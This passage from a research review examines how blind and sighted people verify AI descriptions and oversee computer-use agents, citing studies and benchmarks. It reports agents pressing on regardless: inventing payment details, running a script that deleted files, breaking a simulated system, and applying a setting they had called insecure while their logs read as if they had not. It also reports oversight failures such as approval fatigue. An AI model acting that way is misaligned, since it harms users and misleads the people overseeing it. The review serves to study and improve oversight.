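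Disabled users rated descriptions more highly than nondisabled users did, but were about twice as likely to report errors that had hurt them or made their lives harder. Ninety-one disabled users reported such errors, roughly 19% of those who used these tools, compared with 15 nondisabled users, or roughly 9%. Disabled users may use descriptions more often and for more important things, and may notice some errors only after they have caused problems. The survey can't show whether these explanations are right, because the disabled group included many sighted people with other conditions. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 40% holding a master's degree or doctorate.

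Blind people are not unusual in being wary of AI, since sighted people also say they check its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people representative of the US population, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Each comparison usually takes blind people longer, though, and they cannot make some comparisons without help.

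### Sighted help and its privacy cost

When the stakes are high or the AI gives inconsistent answers, many blind people ask a person for help. This may be a friend or relative, a volunteer on the Be My Eyes app, or trained staff at Aira, a paid service. In interviews by Sakib and colleagues, one participant said they would hang up and call a human volunteer if an AI was "acting weird" about a document or money.

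Checking with a person can prevent serious harm. One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used AI to read tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI gave incorrect information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the respondent checked with a person first. Another respondent asked an AI how to use a tube of ointment, and it told them to chew four tablets twice a day. The error was obvious, but the respondent decided to always confirm such instructions with a person.

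People also use sighted help to learn how far to trust a tool. A participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues compared results with a sighted partner and learned that text recognition did badly on colourful packaging. Others worked a question into ordinary conversation, such as asking a driver what colour their shirt was. These checks take little effort and help people judge later answers when nobody is available to ask.

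Asking another person for help is harder when the matter is private. Silverman and colleagues asked people who used AI image descriptions whether they would prefer an AI or a human to read something sensitive. Among blind and low-vision users, 60% preferred the AI if it neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16% did if it shared them with a technology company. Dey and colleagues also found that people valued being able to keep personal matters from family and friends.

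A sighted person who checks an agent's bank transfer may see the user's account balance, and someone who checks a medical form will learn about the user's illness. The tasks where a mistake would be most serious are often the ones people least want to share. Users can sometimes limit what others see. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues asked their father where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the app would capture the amount due without the account number. An agent could similarly let a user share a single field or message with a helper rather than the whole screen.

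### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistake

A check is less useful if the person draws the wrong lesson from it. The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed often blamed AI errors on their own photography. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said, explaining that the lighting or distance might have been wrong. A participant in the earlier study by Alharbi and colleagues also wondered whether their picture-taking had caused some of the inaccuracies.

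Blind people who blame their photographs for an AI's mistakes are sometimes right. Alharbi and colleagues note that image recognition is less accurate on photographs taken by blind people, partly because developers train it mostly on pictures taken by sighted people. But someone who can't see the photograph can't easily tell whether the picture or the AI caused a mistake. If they blame the picture, they take another one and learn nothing about how often the AI makes mistakes. People's confidence in an answer may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper on a map for blind readers, cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision participants, when they believed a recognition tool, were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones.

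With an agent, people might blame their instructions instead. A shopper who receives the wrong flavour may conclude that they should have specified one, even though the agent could have told them that three flavours cost the same. Sakib and colleagues warn that users who blame themselves for an early error may continue with a task that has already gone wrong. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not observe this, because their six interviews were about identifying objects and getting help with decisions, not supervising agents.

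Adnin and Das found that some users who corrected an AI in conversation wrongly assumed that this would improve its future responses. A user who corrects a delivery address that an agent entered could then not check the address the next week, when the agent may make the same mistake.

### What people report and what observers see

The interviews and the observations show largely the same methods. Blind people draw on what they know, question the AI, try a second tool and turn to a sighted person when they have to. But the two kinds of evidence give different impressions of how well these methods work.

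Interviews include many successful checks, such as the tequila, the corn and the telephone extension, partly because people can't describe an error they never discovered. Researchers who watch the work can count those errors too, which is how Perera and colleagues found that participants had missed about half of the visual mistakes. Similarly, in nearly every ambiguous case that Peng and colleagues reviewed in their field study of a browser agent, the participant had not known there was a choice.

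Observation has the opposite weakness, because people who know researchers are watching probably check more carefully than they would at home. All 12 participants in the spreadsheet study verified their results, whereas people in interviews admit that they don't always check small things. The spreadsheet study is therefore better evidence of whether careful checking works, but the interviews are more useful for learning when people check at all. If both are right, blind users would catch fewer errors in ordinary use than the spreadsheet study suggests, at least in visual work.

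Neither kind of evidence covers low vision well. The coding study had three participants with low vision, and Alharbi and colleagues had one. Sakib and colleagues and Dey and colleagues accepted only people who relied mainly on a screen reader. Magnifier users may check differently, for example by enlarging the total on a checkout page and trusting the rest.

### Which checks work on an agent's actions

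Most of these methods developed as ways to check descriptions. A wrong description changes nothing until someone acts on it, and the can of beans is still on the table for another attempt. An agent's work is similar until the committing step. The user can still inspect a full cart, a draft email or an unsent form if the agent stops there and the user's screen reader can read the page. After that step, a check can still find a mistake but may come too late to prevent its effects.

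| Method | Before the committing step | After the committing step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the action | Safe if doing it twice changes nothing more | May send a second message or place a second order |
| Listening for the program's confirmation | Can show that a draft is saved or an item is in the cart | Can show that something went through, but not that the details were right |
| Inspecting the result with a screen reader | Can catch a wrong address, quantity or ticked box in time | Can find the same mistakes, but the user must then cancel or correct them |
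| Comparing with a fixed fact, such as a product code | Can catch the wrong item before the user pays | Can support a return or complaint |
| Asking the agent | May prompt it to look again | May produce a better account, but does not undo the action |
| Asking a sighted person | Can prevent the mistake, at some cost in time and privacy | Can establish what happened |

The last row is the most serious loss, because people reserve sighted help for the most important cases. Sakib and colleagues argue that calling a volunteer is no longer a solution once an agent has sent a message, submitted a form or confirmed a transaction, which is slightly too strong, because a user can often cancel an order within the hour or restore an earlier version of a document. But users can't undo an email that someone has already read, and they have to discover other mistakes in time to reverse them.

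Taking several photographs has no good equivalent with a computer-use agent either. A user could ask an agent to search for the cheapest water three times and compare the answers, but could not sensibly ask it to buy the water three times. Repetition therefore helps with the part of a task that gathers information, and the user would have to separate that part from the purchase.

The telephone call suggests that it is better to test the result without going through the AI. For a message, the user could look up the recipient's address in their own contacts and compare it with the one in the draft. For a purchase, they could compare the product number in the cart with one from an earlier order. These checks take little effort because the user knows exactly what to look for.

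A blind reader may have access to the original evidence but no practical way to check an answer against it. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a prototype that answers blind readers' questions about scientific documents and keeps the source file and underlying data available. The paper cautions that keeping these records available does not show that opening them is a practical way for a blind reader to check an answer. An agent's action log could have the same problem, since a list of 80 clicks may be readable with a screen reader but take longer to go through than the task itself.

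### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

Asking a second AI is quick, private and possible at any hour. But Perera and colleagues found that agreement between models, or between separate chats with the same model, sometimes gave participants false confidence because the models failed in similar ways.

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models by asking each to find 12 errors planted in a spreadsheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the weakest model found two. Advanced models generally detected incorrect formula references, but many models overlooked obvious anomalies in the numbers.

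Suppose two models each find nine of the 12 errors. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given error is one in four times one in four, or one in 16. On average, both models would miss fewer than one of the 12 errors. But if they miss the same three errors, the second model finds nothing new, and the user hears from both that there are no other errors. Real pairs of models probably fall between these two cases. Newer models make fewer errors, but that alone doesn't make their remaining errors unrelated.

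Two models can also agree because they were given the same incomplete evidence. If a chart extends beyond the edge of a screenshot, both may describe the visible part correctly and miss a mistake outside it. If an agent left a subscription box ticked on the product page, a second model that is shown only the final cart may be unable to detect it. Scanning a barcode or making a phone call is more convincing than asking another model about the same picture, because it provides new evidence.

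Questioning the original AI has similar limits. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed liked to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", and the AI might look again and call it maroon. The second answer may be more accurate, but the user still can't see the shirt. In the study by Alharbi and colleagues, Be My AI apologized when a participant told it that the extension number was wrong. But when another participant asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was a white cane, Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole.

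Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. When a participant photographed a room, one app mentioned a clock and another mentioned a hat. The participant then knew not to rely on either description but still did not know what was in the room.

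## How well sighted people catch an agent's mistakes

Sighted people would probably also have missed some of the mistakes that blind participants overlooked. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how well people supervise an agent when they can see its screen, and the participants did worse than most agent designers assume.

### Three studies of a step-by-step display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. A sighted supervisor can follow the agent's work in two panels. One lists the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions. The other shows the live browser and keeps screenshots, which the user can open from the matching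 line of text. The agent also asks for approval before irreversible actions.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a cart, saving a website's tuna appetizer recipes to a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time, but 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to the end produced a wrong result. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

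The errors were small, and the evidence was often on the screen. When one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching. A screen-reader user would seldom notice an error by chance like this, but the other sighted participants missed it too.

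Some participants saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many found the record of steps too long and repetitive to review.

The second study therefore tried three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished tasks, two-thirds of which had wrong answers. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer,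 they often said that the process looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart did worst, since it drew attention to the sequence of steps, which can look sensible even when a detail such as a price is wrong.

### Faster checks and the same missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record of steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshot. The marks relied on the agent's own account, so the user saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

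Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48), which could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came from accepting two more right answers.

The new display also raised people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. With the old display, people were much more confident in the right answers they accepted (5.1) than in the wrong ones, so doubt was a useful sign of a possible error. With the new display, confidence was almost the same for right answers (4.7) and wrong ones (4.8). Each average for wrong answers is based on only 11 accepted errors, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

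A second experiment found a similar pattern. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) introduces a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, highlights the relevant parts and keeps the filters and search terms the agent had set. The user can change a filter or correct a search on the page itself. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, using either this tool or a full log with links to the sources. When they ended with the right answer, they took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 with the log. They were much more confident with the tool, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

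| | Step list (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Redesigned list | Log and links (Zhang and colleagues) | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when the agent was wrong | 54% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Success when the agent was right | 92% | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The two pairs of columns can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues required people to supply the correct answer, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked only whether the agent's answer was right. In both experiments, though, people did far better when the agent was right than when it was wrong. The conditions also favored careful checking, since participants had no other job, had about five minutes per answer, and could redo the task themselves in a browser. Several participants in the Microsoft study said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday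 life.

### Seeing only what the agent selects

Sighted people also overlook options that the agent skips. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and buried terms. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings. They could pause the recording, let it play to show that they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

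People avoided ten of the 16 types of trick more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. For example, they avoided harmful default settings, such as a pre-ticked subscription box, in 33% of cases alone and 80% when supervising. Avoidance stayed at 100% for four types and fell for two. The percentages for individual tricks are rough because each condition had only about 11 people per trick.

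But people often avoided the traps without recognizing them, by stopping a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Operator's robustness also helped people avoid the traps. The researchers chose it because it was the most robust agent they had tested.

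Participants' attention narrowed to what the agent was doing. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Much the same thing happened with the sparkling water, except that this participant could see the page. Another could only guess that the agent had bought a product because it was the cheapest. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to infer why the agent made its choices. Eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing an action as the display changed.

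Better supervision may depend more on preventing bad actions than on noticing them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user stayed involved. The strategy affected how often users encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at stepping in.

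Suppose an agent makes a harmful choice in 20 tasks out of 100 and its user corrects half of them, leaving ten uncorrected. If agreeing on a plan cuts the harmful choices to ten, only five go uncorrected, even though the user is no better at correcting them. This is encouraging for blind users because they can discuss a plan in words. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that approving a plan does not let users catch a mistake in the details of an action. For example, a user who approves "Find the cheapest water and add it to the cart" learns nothing about the subscription box.

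### Why people approve without reading

Software developers have supervised agents at work for longer than most people, and they take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The paper concludes that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes the practice in these interviews as spot-checking, and cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

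People who carefully review an agent's results do not always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These actions can do harm even if the code is good, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers, possibly because heavier users hear of more incidents and also face more approval requests.

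The largest figures come from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. To measure attention, someone has to plant a request that people should refuse.

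Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that replaces the requests and that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone at home. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth request, because people who approve everything get there sooner. Even if people protecting their own files caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more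 than half.

Approval fatigue occurs when repeated requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The requests look alike and the right answer is nearly always yes, so people get into the habit of approving whatever the request says. Reading carefully also takes a lot of time for each danger caught. If one request in 200 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read, a user spends 50 minutes reading for every danger they could catch. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people pay less attention to a warning as it recurs, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

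The wording of an approval request can make mistakes harder to catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even reading every word didn't tell the user its effect.

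People seem to pay more attention to requests that are rarer and easier to understand. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to act. Users probably reject some plans because they want a change rather than because they see a danger, but they have to read the plan in either case. Tang and colleagues' participants also nearly always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. They supervised only eight tasks, so they had little time to form a habit of approving without checking.

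### What sight contributes

Seeing the screen makes evidence easy to reach, but it is not enough to ensure that people catch an agent's mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, sighted participants accepted 22 of 48 wrong answers, even though they had the evidence in front of them and knew that their job was to judge the answer.

None of these studies compared blind and sighted supervisors on the same agent errors. The blind spreadsheet users and the sighted participants in the Microsoft study both missed roughly half of the errors, but one group was looking for faults in charts and the other for wrong answers to questions about prices and places, so the similar results do not show that sight makes no difference. A fair comparison would give both groups the same finished tasks, let each person use their own screen reader or display, and record the errors they found and the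 time they took.

The results still bear on how to design an agent for blind users, because reading out what a sighted user sees would give them a list of steps that sighted users already find too long. In the 96 agent runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the average run had about 12 steps, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. Someone listening to the whole list would also hear the nine or so irrelevant steps.

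The specification would probably translate better to speech, because it is short and mostly text. In the sparkling water example, its list of assumptions could have included "any flavour is acceptable", which would have shown the user that there was a choice. The ticks are more dangerous, because a spoken "requirement met" would repeat the agent's mistake just as the green tick did, and a blind or low-vision user has less chance of noticing anything that contradicts it.

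Reading out every request for approval would cause the same fatigue. At 300 words a minute, a 50-word request takes ten seconds to hear, so 50 of them would take more than eight minutes. By then, a listener may well be pressing Enter before hearing the whole request.

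## Benchmarks of whether agents stop to ask

Research on approval fatigue suggests that users are likely to stop listening to an agent that asks about everything, but an agent that never asks makes choices its user does not hear about. Programming an agent to request confirmation before every payment or message is easier than getting it to pause when a request leaves something open, which requires the agent to detect the gap itself. Several benchmarks now test this ability, and one uses requests that blind people made in their own work.

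### How Morae decides

Peng and colleagues built Morae after their field study, and it runs the same check at every step. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the user's command, the current page and the actions taken so far, then plans the next actions and identifies the critical ones. An action is critical if it applies a preference the user stated or reveals information needed to tell whether the user has a choice to make. For example, sorting by price is critical when the user wants the cheapest water, because a tie for the lowest price shows up only after sorting.

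The model then writes itself questions about possible ambiguity and answers them. Do several options fit the command? Did the user leave out a date or quantity? Has the page filled in a default? The possible answers are "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" and "not important and proceed". If any answer is "yes", the ambiguity indicator A(i) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The model also judges whether it has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. If it has, the information indicator I(i) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. These determine what the agent does next:

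| Critical actions | A(i) | I(i) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some still to do | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Carries them out |
| Done | 1 | 1 | Pauses and asks the user |
| Done | 1 | 0 | Gathers more detail |
| Done | 0 | 0 or 1 | Proceeds with the next planned action |

At the start of the sparkling-water command, the agent still has critical actions to do, so it searches for the water and sorts the results by price without asking anything. Three flavours share the lowest price, so the choice is ambiguous and A(i) = 1. If the agent has recorded only names and prices, I(i) = 0, and it looks for flavours and ratings. Once it has them, I(i) = 1, so it pauses and describes the three waters. When the user chooses lime, A(i) returns to 0 and the agent adds the lime water to the cart.

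Morae instructs its model to look for defaults and explain them to the user. The model could therefore catch the pre-ticked subscription box, but only if it asks about the box while the product page is open.

A(i) and I(i) are the language model's own judgements, not measurements. If the model does not generate the right question, A(i) stays at 0 and the agent continues. The agent also continues if the model generates the question but cannot answer it, because "unanswerable and proceed" counts as 0. This keeps the agent from stopping constantly, but sometimes the best reason for it to ask the user is that it does not know the answer.

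### The test on 256 tasks

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study. Half needed a pause because the user had left a choice open, and half did not. For each task, they recorded the correct steps and, if a pause was needed, the step at which the agent should pause. They ran every task three times each with Morae, OpenAI's Operator and three simpler versions of Morae.

A pause was correct only if it came at exactly the marked step. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct. Recall is the share of needed pauses that the agent made, excluding tasks where it paused too early. Those early pauses counted against precision instead. About two in five of Morae's pauses were premature or unnecessary (59.7% precision), and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made (69.8% recall). Operator had almost the same precision (58.7%) but lower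 recall (59.1%).

Overall, Morae succeeded on 55.2% of tasks and Operator on 53.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the two agents had different strengths. The published rates also make it possible to work out roughly how each one failed:

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks that needed a pause** | | |
| Paused at the right step | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Paused too early | 6% | 14% |
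| Paused too late or not at all | 28% | 35% |
| **Tasks that needed no pause** | | |
| Finished without pausing | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Paused needlessly | 38% | 22% |
| Failed in another way | 17% | 23% |

Morae was better than Operator at stopping when it should, but it also interrupted far more of the tasks that needed no input. It had a small overall lead on a test with equal numbers of each kind of task. At these rates, Morae would lead only if more than about 42% of tasks needed a pause. In the field study, the annotators found that the agent should have consulted the user in 182 of the 484 tasks it reported finishing, or 38%. If 38% of the test's tasks had needed a pause, Operator would lead by about one percentage point.

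The simpler versions show which parts of Morae's method matter. When the researchers just told the agent to pause if the user's preference was unclear and gave it three examples, its recall was 18.6%. Having the agent ask itself new questions at every step raised recall to 57.9%, but precision was 32.6% because the agent often stopped before it had done enough of the task to offer a useful choice. Planning the critical actions first nearly doubled precision and also raised recall.

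Morae had an advantage over Operator in this test because the researchers had designed its method using other tasks from the same four people. The scoring was also strict. An agent that asked about the flavour one step late would fail, even if it had not yet added anything to the cart and so had done the user no harm.

### What each mistake costs the user

Overall success counts a missed pause and a needless one as equally bad, but they have different consequences. After a missed pause, a sighted user may still notice the other flavours on the results page and stop the agent. Participants in the field study almost never knew they had missed a choice, so they couldn't correct it and had no reason to word the next command more precisely.

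A needless pause wastes the user's time and breaks their concentration. The user may have moved to another program while the agent worked, and has to return, listen to the question and its options, and work out which part of the task it concerns. A sighted user can often do this at a glance. A few such interruptions could cancel out the roughly three minutes the agent saved per task in the field study.

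If an agent stops too early, the user may also have to answer without the relevant facts. Someone who hears "Which flavour would you like?" before the agent has searched cannot know which flavours are cheapest, and may choose one that costs more than they wanted to pay.

For most purchases, a missed pause is probably worse than a needless one, so Morae's balance between the two suits blind users better than its overall score suggests. In a later trial, blind and low-vision participants preferred it even though it took longer. But an agent that interrupts 38% of straightforward tasks would be tiresome to use every day.

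### Pressing on regardless

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep going when they should not. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, is named after "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or appropriate. The name does not refer to vision.

The benchmark has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In 30, the request sounds harmless but the context makes it harmful, as when the text the user wants posted turns out to be a death threat. Another 30 are ambiguous or leave out essential details. The last 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as finding a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago.

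Across nine models, agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. On the ambiguous tasks, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. Claude Opus 4 did best on these but made unjustified assumptions in 56.7%. GPT-5, the model OLLA's users had in the diary study, did so in 86.6%.

On the ambiguous tasks, agents made mistakes like those in the recordings. They invented email addresses and money transfer amounts, and overlooked pre-set options such as subscriptions. In one task, the user wanted to run a script to tidy a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files.

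Blind users may also ask for something impossible because they don't know what an unfamiliar program can do. Participants in the browser field study made 28 impossible requests in a week. Ideally, an agent would tell the user at once that the request is impossible, but agents in BLIND-ACT often kept trying. When the user asked for a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk, some agents failed in the graphical interface and then turned to system commands, which sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start.

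The 80.8% figure comes from tasks that Shayegani and colleagues refined through trial runs until the tasks reliably provoked the behaviour, so it does not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The benchmark also has no tasks where going ahead was the right choice, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. It measures roughly how often agents fail to pause when they should, but not how often they pause needlessly. Another language model judged the results and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time, although this check covered only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1.

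Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context reduced the average rate only to 65.2%, and also telling them to reflect before each step reduced it only to 61.4%. With both instructions, the rate fell most for Claude Opus 4, from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1, from 84.4% to 44.4%.

Some agents recognized a problem and went ahead anyway. In one task, the user wanted to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. An agent wrote that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then applied the insecure one. A blind user who read that reasoning in the agent's log could easily conclude that the agent had chosen the safer setting.

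### Newer agents

The models in BLIND-ACT date from 2025 or earlier. Tests from October and November 2026 show that newer agents carry out actions much more reliably but still often fail to ask for what they need.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone and a history of what the phone's fictional owner had done. The history contained some of the missing details, but the agent could get others only by asking. For example, when the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past bookings identify the restaurant, but not the time or the number of people. A language model played the owner and answered the agent's questions.

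Claude Opus 5 did best. It satisfied 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out actions, such as making a booking, but it got every detail right in only 47.7% of its tasks. It asked for 44% of the details it could get only from the user, while the other agents asked for 11% to 26%. Although the agents asked for so few of these details, 23% to 40% of their requests for information were unnecessary or repeated.

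When Ning and colleagues added a separate clarification stage, agents asked for more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but they also asked more unnecessary questions. This trade-off is similar to Morae's.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents ask users questions. A language model played 44 people with different backgrounds, phrasing 74 web tasks as those people would and answering the agents' questions. Some tasks involved finding information, and others involved actions such as sending an email or booking a stay. GPT-6 Astra asked the most, with at least one question in 23% of information tasks and 54% of action tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% and 49%. None of the other seven agents asked in more than 5% of information tasks.

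Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were still useful, because some users had wanted to review the work before the agent finished, and the agents were often seeking their approval. GPT-6 Astra asked most often, but only 15% of its 158 questions were about something missing from the request, compared with 24% across all the agents.

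The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Task completion for the 44 simulated people barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. For action tasks where the original instructions were already complete, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, though this drop is based on only 36 tasks and could be partly chance. In some of the failures, the simulated user invented a requirement when answering, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it. Real users know what they want better than a simulated one does, so the test may exaggerate the harm, but a needless question can still lead someone to specify a detail they did not care about that rules out a good result.

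An agent that asks a question must also act correctly on the answer, for example by putting the flavour the user chose in the cart. Where a simulated person's request scored worse than the original instructions, the main reason in 60% of cases was that the agent acted on a requirement the user had given but got it wrong. Kodandaram and colleagues saw similar failures in their diary study, where agents changed the font but not the size.

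Some newer models do better when the ambiguity is narrower. In *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the user wears a camera and refers to something in view, such as the tortillas they are using and want added to an online cart. In 28 of its tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing, and the agent can ask which one the user means. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 23 of these, compared with 11 for the weakest model, Kimi K2.6. Terra completed all 28 when the instructions spelled out what the user wanted, so the ambiguity accounted for its five failures. Agents sometimes chose an item before finding out which one the user meant. Blind users may be especially likely to make ambiguous requests like these, because they may not know that two similar packages are in view.

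Training can also help agents decide whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained agents to weigh the value of a question, and in a standard test they asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. They decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods that asked about equally often differed considerably in this accuracy, so counting questions is a poor way to compare agents. However, the test used written instructions and did not require agents to spot a tie or a ticked box on a page.

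None of these 2026 benchmarks had blind people answer the agent's questions, so they measure whether an agent asks for the right information but not whether its questions are practical to answer by ear.

### A threshold that depends on the stakes

At each step, Morae either pauses or continues, using the same rule for every kind of action. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step's need for a pause, based on how uncertain the agent is and how much the user is likely to care. The agent would stop when the score passed a threshold. The threshold would be lower for a payment than for scrolling, so a small doubt would be enough to stop the agent before it paid. They have not yet built or tested this version.

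One simple way to set the threshold is to have the agent ask when the probability that its choice is wrong, multiplied by the harm of that mistake, is greater than the burden of the question. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds to hear and answer. If the wrong flavour is as annoying to the user as losing 100 seconds, the agent should ask when it is more than 20% likely to choose wrongly. If sending money to the wrong person would take three hours to sort out, it should ask when the probability is above about 0.2%. Scrolling too far takes a second to reverse, so it is never worth asking about.

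Thresholds for asking that work for sighted users may not suit blind users. Questions take longer to hear than to read, which is a reason to ask fewer of them, but blind users may also need to be asked more often because mistakes are harder for them to notice. Participants in the diary study wanted a say in tasks that were hard to verify, as well as in important or ambiguous ones. This suggests that agents should ask more readily about colours, charts and formatting, which a designer might treat as minor because a sighted user can check them instantly.

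People also differ in how often they want to be asked. One participant in Morae's trial was comfortable letting the agent proceed, but thought others might want more pauses and suggested letting users set the level. A single setting would be easy to understand, but it wouldn't suit someone who wants many questions about travel and none about groceries. Separate settings for money, messages, files and shopping would allow for such differences without making users configure every kind of action.

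Peng and colleagues suggest learning the threshold from how each person uses the agent. This could reduce needless questions, but if a user never objects to the agent's choices, it might infer that they do not mind when they do not know there was a choice. It would then ask even less, giving the user even fewer chances to object. Answers to questions are better evidence. If someone has said "any flavour" ten times, the agent can reasonably stop asking about flavours, but those answers do not show whether they want a monthly subscription.

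## Trials of confirmations and spoken feedback with blind participants

Benchmarks can show whether an agent stops to ask at the right moment, but not whether a blind user can understand the spoken question and answer it. Only a few small trials offer evidence on this. In the most relevant one, Peng and colleagues had blind and low-vision people use two other agents and Morae, their own agent, which pauses to let users make choices.

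### What Morae's users hear

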